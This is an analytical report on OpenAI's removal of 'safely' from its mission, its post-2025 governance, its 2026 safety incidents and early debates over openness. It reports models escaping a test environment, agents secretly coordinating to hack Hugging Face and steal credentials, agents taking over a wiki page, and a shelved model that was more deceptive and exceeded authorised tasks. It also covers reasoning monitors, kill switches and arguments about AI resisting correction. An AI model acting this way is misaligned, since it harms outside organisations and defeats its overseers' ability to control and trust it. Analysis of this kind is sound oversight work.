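If "benefits" means an expected net gain, the release passes. With these gains and losses, a board that looked only at expected value would accept any chance of disaster below about 4.8%. If the mission also contains the word "safely", and the directors take this to mean that the chance of disaster may not exceed 1%, the release fails, and would still fail if the gain were ten times as large.

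Both readings lead to the same decision if the possible disaster is bad enough. With a loss of 20,000 instead of 2,000, the expected value is 98 − 400, or −302, so the board should refuse even without the word "safely". The same applies to a 2% chance of human extinction. The word would matter more for serious but limited disasters, such as a cyberattack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month, which a board might be tempted to offset against large gains elsewhere.

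The rule in paragraph 8 can also change the result. Suppose that 60 of the 100 units are profit for shareholders. A board that could count this profit would still get an expected value of +58 and might approve the release. If the directors may consider only the mission and don't count the profit as part of it, the gain falls to 40 and the expected value to 39.2 − 40, or −0.8, so they would have to refuse. The rule can therefore stop some of the releases that "safely" would have stopped, even if the mission doesn't mention safety.

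But directors could still try to count the profit by arguing that it serves the mission. OpenAI made a similar argument to Bonta in support of the restructuring, writing that if it could not compete with better-funded businesses, its ability to ensure beneficial AGI "will be compromised". A director who sincerely believed this could count part of the 60 units as a benefit to humanity, because the revenue would keep OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. Paragraph 8 forbids directors to consider shareholders' financial interests, but it does not clearly stop them from considering how the company could use the money to benefit humanity.

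Restoring "safely" would not settle the matter either, because the word sets no numerical limit. A 1% ceiling is only one reading of it, and the same release would pass under a 3% ceiling. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, an essay about the restructuring, urged OpenAI to use the company's certificate to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit all of humanity. Such a definition would do more to settle the matter than restoring the word. In the meantime, the Safety and Security Committee could adopt a 1% ceiling and halt any release that exceeded it, but its members are free to choose a different test.

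### Ebrahim's objection and OpenAI's position

Ebrahim argues that the boards of the Foundation and the company will be hard to hold to account on safety, because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. He adds that nearly all the directors serve on both boards, so they would have to oversee themselves. He faults OpenAI's board for apparently abandoning its mission of safety and the attorneys general for letting it do so.

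He is partly right about the wording. If an attorney general sued over the release in the example, OpenAI could reply that its directors had considered only the mission and expected humanity to gain. The attorney general would have to persuade a judge that "benefits" excludes such a gamble, and the word "safely" would make that easier. Delaware's description of the mission would help the attorney general, but OpenAI could object that it comes from a press release.

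Ebrahim is less convincing when he connects this difficulty to the deletion. The nonprofit's certificate has had the same mission sentence since 2020, and the 2015 version did not mention safety. The boards were not much easier to hold to account in 2023, when "safely" was in the tax return, because the word was never in the purpose clause that courts would have started from. Ebrahim also asks whether Bonta knew about the deletion. Bonta's office reached its agreement with OpenAI three weeks before Altman signed the return, so Bonta did not yet have a filed return to object to.

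Ebrahim sees the changes to the mission statement as an explicit signal that OpenAI is putting profits above the safety of its products. This is wrong as a description of the directors' duties, because the company's certificate forbids them to consider shareholders' profits in safety decisions, a condition Ebrahim himself lists among those designed to promote safety. His view may or may not be right as a guess about OpenAI's motives.

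His worry about the overlapping boards is more serious, because few outsiders can enforce the company's duties. Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a May 2025 letter that only significant shareholders can sue to enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's stated benefit. No reported case had involved such a suit in the decade or so since Delaware created this type of company. Shareholders have little reason to object when a company puts profit ahead of caution. The attorneys general can act, but mainly through their agreements and through the nonprofit, most of whose directors also sit on the company's board.

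The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee has since provided some evidence, testifying in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models.

Ebrahim prefers structures that leave a charity with more power. When Health Net, a nonprofit health insurer in California, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation. The OpenAI Foundation got 26%. With an 80% stake, it would not need special stock to outvote other shareholders, and if its board were also separate from the company's, its directors would not be overseeing themselves. Putting "safely" back into the mission would not change the foundation's stake or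 its board.

OpenAI maintains that its goal is unchanged. In May 2025, before Ebrahim published his essay, it told Bonta in a letter that the mission of both the nonprofit and the new company would "remain the same as it is today". The certificates support this for the period since 2020. The purpose that OpenAI's founders filed in Delaware was to fund research on AI, with no mention of AGI, so it does not support the letter's other statement that the founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

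In the letter, OpenAI also describes its mission to the attorney general as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity", apparently without noticing any difference. This description could help its critics. If the mission has not changed, OpenAI cannot easily claim later that safety was never part of it. Insisting that the deletion changed nothing therefore strengthens the argument that OpenAI's directors still have a duty to develop AGI safely.

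### Did the change of structure matter more?

The Not For Private Gain coalition thinks that OpenAI's structure matters more than the wording of its mission. Its open letter of April 2025 was about the nonprofit's control of the business and did not rely on the tax return. In September 2026, ten months after Altman signed the return without "safely", the coalition checked OpenAI's compliance with the agreements point by point. It marked OpenAI as compliant with the promise to keep the nonprofit's mission unchanged, and wrote that there had been "no public updates" to the mission since the restructuring. If the coalition knew about the new mission line, it did not consider the new wording a change of mission.

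The contracts from before the restructuring support the coalition's view. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed one of the companies in the old structure. A notice to investors on its front describes OpenAI's mission as developing "safe artificial general intelligence" that benefits everyone. The company had to put this mission and the Charter's principles ahead of profit, and OpenAI warned investors that the company might never make a profit. Not For Private Gain quotes the same terms from the operating agreement of OpenAI's main business.

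These agreements were binding contracts, unlike the mission line, and the mission they stated included the word "safe". OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. The table compares the old and new structures, based on these agreements and the coalition's November 2025 statement.

| | Before the restructuring | Since 28 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission of the business | Ensuring that "safe" AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity | Ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |
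| Mission and profit | Mission first in every decision | Mission alone on safety and security; a balance of interests on everything else |
| The nonprofit's control | Full management of the business | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| AGI, once built | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No such reservation |
| The Charter | Ahead of profit by contract | Published by agreement with the attorneys general, but not in the company's certificate |

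OpenAI had recently praised the old structure in its letter to Bonta. To defend its 2019 restructuring, it quoted a group of former employees who had called nonprofit control of the business a "fundamental safeguard" against straying from the mission. They had written this in support of Musk's lawsuit. Five months after the letter, OpenAI replaced the nonprofit's full management control with the power to choose directors and a say over safety.

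The nonprofit's power to choose directors has limits. According to Not For Private Gain, other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could in principle use this to remove a director who they felt cared too much about the mission. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares, which pays out if the company's shares rise at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. Members of the Safety and Security Committee may consider only the mission, but a larger endowment would help the nonprofit pursue it, so the warrant creates the same difficulty as the profits in the example.

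The attorneys general lost some power because the nonprofit they oversee used to manage the whole business and now has a smaller role. But they also gained the power to enforce written conditions, 20 by the coalition's count, and OpenAI's leaders must meet with them regularly, so in practice the attorneys general may watch OpenAI more closely than before.

In May 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain asked for the company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first in all decisions, as the old operating agreement did. The attorneys general secured this only for decisions about safety and security. In other decisions, as The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* also notes, directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. The coalition especially regrets that lobbying is not explicitly covered. OpenAI's directors could apparently consider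 profits when deciding whether to oppose an AI safety law, though not when deciding whether to release a model the law covers.

The protection therefore depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it decides this. Neither the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority nor the wording of the committee's approval right is public. Executives might want to cut two weeks of testing to launch before a competitor. If the cut counts as a safety issue, the directors cannot consider the sales OpenAI would lose by waiting, and the committee can insist on the full tests. If OpenAI treats it as a scheduling issue, the directors can weigh those sales against the mission, and the committee might not hear about it until the model is nearly ready for release.

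## Has OpenAI given safety less weight since the change?

Some of OpenAI's conduct since November 2025 suggests that it gives safety less weight, and some suggests the opposite, but no public evidence connects any of it to the removal of "safely". In July 2026 its models broke into another company's systems after staff had let a suspicious test continue. Over the next three months OpenAI paused training twice, shelved a model it had planned to release, and appointed to the nonprofit's board a researcher who thinks the whole industry is taking unacceptable risks.

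The weight a company gives to safety is easiest to see when safety conflicts with something else it wants, such as an earlier launch. The best evidence would be two similar conflicts, one before the change and one after, that OpenAI resolved differently. Counting accidents or pauses is a poor substitute, because more capable models can do more damage and give an equally careful developer more reasons to pause.

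Much else changed at about the same time. OpenAI restructured three weeks before Altman signed the return. Its models then became much better at hacking, and lawmakers took notice. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed security incidents involving their models that summer, and members of Congress stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. If OpenAI became more careful in August, it may have done so because it was worried about Congress.

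### A policy that OpenAI loosened earlier

OpenAI loosened one of its main safety policies seven months before Altman signed the return. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its 15 April version, covers models that could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities under it: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. A model that reaches "High" in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions.

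The disputed clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to back this up.

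Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and anyone can use it anonymously. OpenAI has a model with the same ability and had planned to check every user's identity and block dangerous answers. It could now drop the identity checks, on the grounds that an attacker would use the rival's model instead. It would have to disclose this publicly and keep enough of its other safeguards to remain more careful than the rival.

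The least careful lab can thus lower the standard for the others, even if each of them stays slightly more careful than that lab. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote two critics who objected to the clause for this reason. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus said that competitive pressure, not safety, governs OpenAI's decisions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained instead that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular use), but he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Goldman and Kahn also write that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, but they leave out the conditions.

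When OpenAI adopted the clause, its most recent tax return still had "safely" in the mission line, so the word did not prevent the change. The framework opens with the version of the mission sentence that lacks the word, and in the next sentence OpenAI commits to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems".

### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

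Not For Private Gain (2026) gives the most detailed critical account. OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 AI agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 took part in an attack. The agents stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

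OpenAI's priorities are clearer from its staff's decisions before the attack than from the attack itself. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It was not running its usual monitors of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system uses roughly 20% as much as running the models it monitors.

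These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI gave safety too little weight in mid-2026, because its staff could have stopped and chose to carry on. But they may have misjudged the danger rather than tolerated it. Not For Private Gain itself writes that a team had noticed agents from separate tests communicating as early as May and that nobody understood the significance. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems, which suggests that the whole industry was testing hacking skills with inadequate containment. The coalition says OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. There is also no comparable decision from 2023, when "safely" was in the mission line, to show that OpenAI would have stopped the test then.

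OpenAI was slow to disclose at least one other incident. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not made this public.

### Did the Safety and Security Committee act?

The people known to have made the decisions in June and July worked for the company. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier containment failures or had any say in resuming the tests. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

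The committee uses its powers at least sometimes. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* (transcript dated 12 May 2026) that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had held up other models "many other times", and that the company had not pushed back. However, there are no public details of when or why the committee requested the two delays. The committee has existed since May 2024, so both requests may have come before OpenAI deleted "safely". Kolter was also talking about releases, whereas the July incident involved models that OpenAI was still testing.

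The coalition doubts that the committee has the capacity to monitor such tests. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September, and OpenAI did not answer a question about his view of its safety practices, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. His silence is weak evidence that the committee did nothing, since a board committee may have good reasons to keep quiet during an investigation.

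OpenAI may also have treated the 7 July restart as an engineering decision, in which case the committee and the other directors may not have heard of it.

### The report card and the lawsuits

A year after OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general, critics assessed its compliance in the *OpenAI Report Card*. They found that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" on nonprofit control but not the intent. They were harsher on safety, writing that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since".

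The second half of that verdict is doubtful. The summary says OpenAI closed four teams after the restructuring, but the fuller explanation below it says the closures took place over "roughly two years". OpenAI must therefore have closed some of them well before it deleted the word "safely". The critics' source for the count is a blog post. Closing a team also does not necessarily end its work, since a company can move the researchers elsewhere. The closure of the Preparedness team is more worrying because the critics place it just before the July incident. The critics also report that California's attorney general is investigating the incident and that the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, but neither investigation is a finding of wrongdoing.

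Not For Private Gain's September assessment was more mixed. The coalition rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases but "potentially noncompliant" on the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, citing the July incident. It also objected to a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The coalition calls this policy a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The newer policy largely covers models that OpenAI releases, so it would have barely applied to the July tests, and it omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer policy, so the coalition doubts OpenAI's commitment to promises found only in the older one.

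OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the page introducing the policy, states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The newer policy is broader than the Preparedness Framework in that it covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI dropped from the older framework in April 2025.

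OpenAI also faces lawsuits over the safety of its products. In its agreement with California, it promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers and others. The coalition rates OpenAI "partially compliant" with this commitment because it has taken a number of steps to protect minors, but plaintiffs including Florida's attorney general allege that those steps are inadequate. A lawsuit filed in 2026 may concern design choices that OpenAI made years earlier. A plaintiff could therefore win by proving that a safeguard was inadequate without showing that OpenAI had become less careful since November 2025.

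### The two pauses

OpenAI began to slow down in August. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that it was also holding back its largest planned training run. It wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI did not say in the statement who ordered the pause.

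Forlini calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. That is probably true of training, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had already described a smaller step on 20 July. The company had suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks because it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

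A sceptic could reply that OpenAI was only keeping an old promise. Its April 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra "as required by" the framework. OpenAI arguably did less than it had promised, since it continued some training and tests of Astra that met its new security standards. In its defence, it had found only that Astra might be at the Critical level, and it was specifying new safeguards as it went. But it had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and Not For Private Gain complains that it improvised the safeguards instead.

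Keeping a promise is still evidence of some commitment when it requires a sacrifice. If OpenAI had cared only about speed, it could have rated Astra just below the threshold. But the delay was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and according to Сизов it deployed Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level.

The second pause is harder to explain as compliance with an existing rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes how the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Still, a second escape within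 three months suggests that the August safeguards were not good enough, and OpenAI may have felt that it had little choice but to pause, since California was already investigating the first escape.

### A shelved model and the first safety cases

During the second pause, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

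This is better evidence than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a planned product after its own tests, when no outside company had been attacked. The best counterargument is that a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. OpenAI also had a replacement fairly soon. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* covered the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

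On 28 September, the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI set out its plans for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Regulators and engineers use them in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

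Seven weeks later, in its November post on managing risk, OpenAI presented safety cases as part of its practice. It also required a review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. Frontier training now ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if they had been able and willing to give such an order on 27 June.

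OpenAI either made rapid progress in those seven weeks or began using the term for something less rigorous than it meant in September. It still writes the safety cases itself and decides whether they are good enough, though it has since let outside assessors examine some of its work. It can also relax the requirements, as it did with parts of the Preparedness Framework.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

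The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that its board had appointed Paul Christiano as a member and that he would join the Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI standards for the US government. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), board chair Bret Taylor praised his work on "the hardest questions posed by increasingly capable systems".

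Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He stressed that his estimates were subjective, and put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within several months to several years, after which progress could become too fast for safety work to keep up. He joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the danger if it "rises to the occasion".

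The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move. OpenAI had agreed to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and it did so about seven weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over its safety practices. It had to appoint someone, but it didn't have to choose Christiano. In July the nonprofit had added two chief executives from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, and it could have met the requirement with another executive who stayed off the company's board. Instead it chose someone who was likely to ask awkward questions and was qualified to judge the answers.

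However, one new member cannot control the committee, and Christiano's presence does not show that it has become stricter. He asked readers not to take his decision to join as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they described human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than let it take control of the future away from people.

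Their two principles are that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a lab should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold. They suggest perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. A model that is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. But perplexity doesn't measure whether people can still supervise the model, so OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

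The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs observe it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is a little unfair, since OpenAI names a condition for going further, but he is right that the statement does not yet stop OpenAI from doing anything.

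OpenAI argues that all labs need the same rules because otherwise the cautious ones will fall behind. It used similar reasoning in the Preparedness Framework, under which a rival's carelessness could justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI. In both cases, OpenAI's caution depends partly on how its competitors behave. In the Charter, by contrast, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with a careful rival without asking anyone else to do the same.

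### Did anyone cite the mission?

When OpenAI announced the August pause, it wrote, "Alignment research is central to our mission", and then gave the mission in the wording without "safely". OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* makes a similar connection, with the demand that powerful systems "remain safe" immediately before the same mission sentence. OpenAI thus uses the shorter sentence as a reason for safety work, as it already did in the April 2025 framework.

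Other people involved gave different reasons. Christiano does not mention the mission in his statement. Altman and Brockman open their proposal with a "core belief" about human empowerment. Jain referred to the company's standards. Among the critiques, the report card links the deletion to OpenAI's later conduct but offers no evidence beyond the order of events. Nobody who took part in these decisions seems to have said publicly that the missing word made any difference.

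The order of events does not support the critics' theory very well either. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework while "safely" was still in its mission line. After deleting the word, it let a dangerous test continue, and then, without restoring the word, it adopted stricter rules than it had ever had. It fairly clearly loosened the framework mainly because of competition, and adopted the stricter rules mainly because of Astra's hacking skills and the attack on Hugging Face. The wording of a tax return therefore seems unlikely to have had a large effect, especially as the engineers who resumed the tests on 7 July had probably never read it.

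It is harder to rule out that the deletion was a symptom of declining interest in safety. If commercial pressure made OpenAI's leaders less interested in safety in 2025, they might have cared less about both the word "safely" and the monitoring of tests, without either change causing the other. The stricter rules since August do not refute this, because the danger had also grown, and even a less concerned company might have responded to it.

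The committee's records would be much better evidence. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in its first annual report what the committee knew before the July incident and when the committee has delayed or halted a model. If the records showed a director defending a risky release by arguing that the mission requires AGI to be beneficial but no longer mentions safety, that would be the first direct evidence that the deletion had changed a decision.

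## What did OpenAI's founders promise to publish?

OpenAI removed a promise of openness from its mission line about six years before it removed "safely". In their official documents, the founders had promised less than the company's name suggests, though Altman promised much more in an interview. They also expected to become less open as AI grew more powerful, and soon said so in public as well as in private. They were less frank about one reason for being so open at the start, which was that openness helped them hire people.

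### The official promises

In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI wrote that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also said it would share its "patents (if any)" with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions.

OpenAI promised only to encourage researchers to publish, and it did not say what would happen if a researcher wanted to publish something that the directors thought dangerous. Because of the "or", a short blog post about a new system would count as much as the complete code. OpenAI did not mention trained weights or data. The promise about patents is firmer, since it covers all of them, but a company that keeps an invention secret does not need a patent for it. OpenAI warned in the announcement that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but it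 did not connect this danger with publishing.

Earlier drafts went further. On 8 December, Musk and Altman exchanged versions of the opening paragraphs, which a reader has compiled with many of the founders' other messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Both versions included disseminating AI technology "as broadly as possible" among OpenAI's aims. Three days later, OpenAI wrote only that it believed AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", without saying that it would distribute the technology itself.

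The Delaware authorities received OpenAI's certificate of incorporation on the same day as those drafts. In its purpose clause, OpenAI promised to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open sourcing software means publishing its code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The clause requires OpenAI only to try to do this, and the certificate doesn't explain when open sourcing is "applicable".

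If the lab that made Heron had the same clause in its certificate, its directors would have to consider releasing the program that checks Heron's proofs, which is useful and harmless. They could decline to release Heron itself on the grounds that helping criminals break into hospitals would not benefit the public. A harmless program that a competitor would want is a harder case. The directors might say that open sourcing it was not "applicable" because it would cost the lab money, but that would be a strained reading for a charity that had also declared it was not organised for anyone's private gain.

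In the mission line of its returns for 2016 and 2017, which Willison reproduces, OpenAI wrote that it was trying to build AI as part of a larger community and wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". This wish doesn't mention research or code. A lab can announce that it plans to train a larger model, or that its latest model writes convincing essays, without explaining how to build either, so OpenAI could have met this aim without publishing any science. On a more generous reading, sharing a capability means letting people use it.

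OpenAI used almost the same sentence when it registered as a charity in California in August 2017, but introduced it with "To that end". The goal was to help the world build safe AI and to distribute the benefits widely and evenly. Openness was a means to that goal, so OpenAI could abandon openness if it no longer served the goal.

OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption contains its least hedged official statement about publishing research. According to ABC News, OpenAI told the IRS that it intended to make its research "freely available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis". The quoted passage has no exception for dangerous research, but OpenAI stated only an intention, which it could later change.

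### Why the founders wanted many AIs

Altman made the broadest promise in December 2015, in an interview that he and Musk, OpenAI's co-chairs, gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) quotes the interview. Altman said he expected OpenAI's technology to surpass human intelligence, and that it would be open source. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he said, without attaching any condition about safety. People who adapted the technology would not have to share their versions.

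Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that humanity already restrains such people because most humans are good and can act together. He thought that many AIs would similarly stop the occasional bad actor, and that it would be more dangerous if a single AI was far more powerful than anything else and it went wrong or someone malicious controlled it. Musk also preferred many AIs to a few, especially if each was an extension of an individual's will. He was particularly afraid of Google's AI lab DeepMind, and two months later he complained in an email about its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

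This argument works only if most users have good intentions and at least two other conditions hold. Brockman named the first in answers he drafted for a Wired fact checker in March 2016, where he said the agents must have "about the same capabilities" to keep a bad actor in check. The second is that the agents must be able to act in time. If one person in a thousand uses AI to design a virus, the other 999 can help only if their AIs find a vaccine, and people manufacture it, before the virus has spread.

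The founders also had practical reasons for openness. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, his 2016 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Brockman said that publishing let labs pool their resources, make breakthroughs faster and attract top scientists. He also said that companies stayed competitive by publishing their basic research but not the details of their products. DeepMind, for example, had published the techniques its systems used to learn Atari video games, but not its work on using those techniques to make Google's data centres more efficient. OpenAI had no products to protect at the time, so it could be more open than Google.

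### Alexander's objection

Alexander published his post six days after OpenAI's announcement. He begins with an alternative history in which rich and learned people in the 1920s worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can make from car parts, but that destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household, and everyone dies within a week.

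Alexander argues that the founders were asking the wrong question about AI. They asked who would use a superhuman AI, but he doubts that anyone will be able to control one. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start. Alexander had hoped the careful side would get one by attracting the best researchers, but Dr. Good would lose it by publishing everything.

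Suppose that Dr. Good has worked out how to build a powerful AI and needs two years to test it, while Dr. Amoral is two and a half years behind. If Dr. Good keeps the method secret, the safe AI arrives six months before the unsafe one. If Dr. Good publishes it and Dr. Amoral needs three months to copy it, the unsafe AI arrives 21 months before the safe one. Dr. Good is equally careful in both cases, but open publication lets the most careless person with the necessary equipment set the pace for everyone.

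Alexander takes seriously the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from far below human intelligence to far above it in about a month. He writes that evolution took about 20 million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get from there to people with nuclear weapons. He suspects that the last stretch took mostly bigger brains and few new ideas. Developers who knew how to build an AI as clever as a cow might then need little besides more computing power.

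In a hard takeoff, the balance the founders envisioned among many AIs would have no time to form. Tests would also be less informative, because an AI that behaved well when it was as intelligent as a cow might behave quite differently, and resist correction, once it was smarter than its makers. Researchers would need to do a lot of careful work on the weaker system first, but if it were open source, Dr. Amoral could scale it up before they finished.

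Finally, Alexander argues that openness protects people against a smaller danger, a company's monopoly on AI. Governments can break up monopolies, and software is cheap to copy. A company could escape government control only if its AI became strong enough to defeat the US military before anyone reacted. That would take a very fast takeoff, which is also when giving the research to everyone would be most dangerous. Openness is therefore a bad way to protect people from a monopoly when they most need protection.

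Alexander accepts that the founders' approach makes sense if progress is slow and AI is easy to control. The last step of his argument is the weakest, because he assumes that the government will be both willing and able to restrain a company, and says little about what happens if the government itself abuses AI. He would prefer limited constitutional government to rule by Google, but thinks the difference is trivial compared to human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, or that a permanent dictatorship would be nearly as bad, could reasonably disagree.

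### The replies

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered Alexander in March 2016 with *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that a fast takeoff was unlikely. The first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and it would already use them fairly efficiently, so neither resources nor efficiency could suddenly multiply. It would also need time to gather knowledge from the world. For the same reasons, secret projects would be hard to hide, and governments could stop them if the public insisted.

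If advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, there are fewer possible Dr. Amorals, but one careless company or government with a large data centre would be enough. Relying on governments to stop secret projects is also risky, because a government may be running one.

Hibbard's better reply is to ask how anyone would know that Dr. Good was good. Alexander can stipulate it in a story, but outsiders can't check the intentions or the tests of a lab that works in secret. Hibbard compares this with Volkswagen, which used trade secrecy to hide what its cars' emissions software did. This is a strong argument for openness about what an AI does and how its developer tests it, but a weaker one for publishing everything needed to build another.

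Unlike the founders, Hibbard expected a few large AIs to dominate, because intelligent systems would earn money that would pay for more intelligence. He wanted transparency so that the public could supervise these AIs.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considered the fear of concentrated power justified and reported that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, agreed with Alexander and went further. He thought OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous simply by becoming a close competitor, and that OpenAI's published results could help create other competitors who cared less about safety.

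### Sutskever's email

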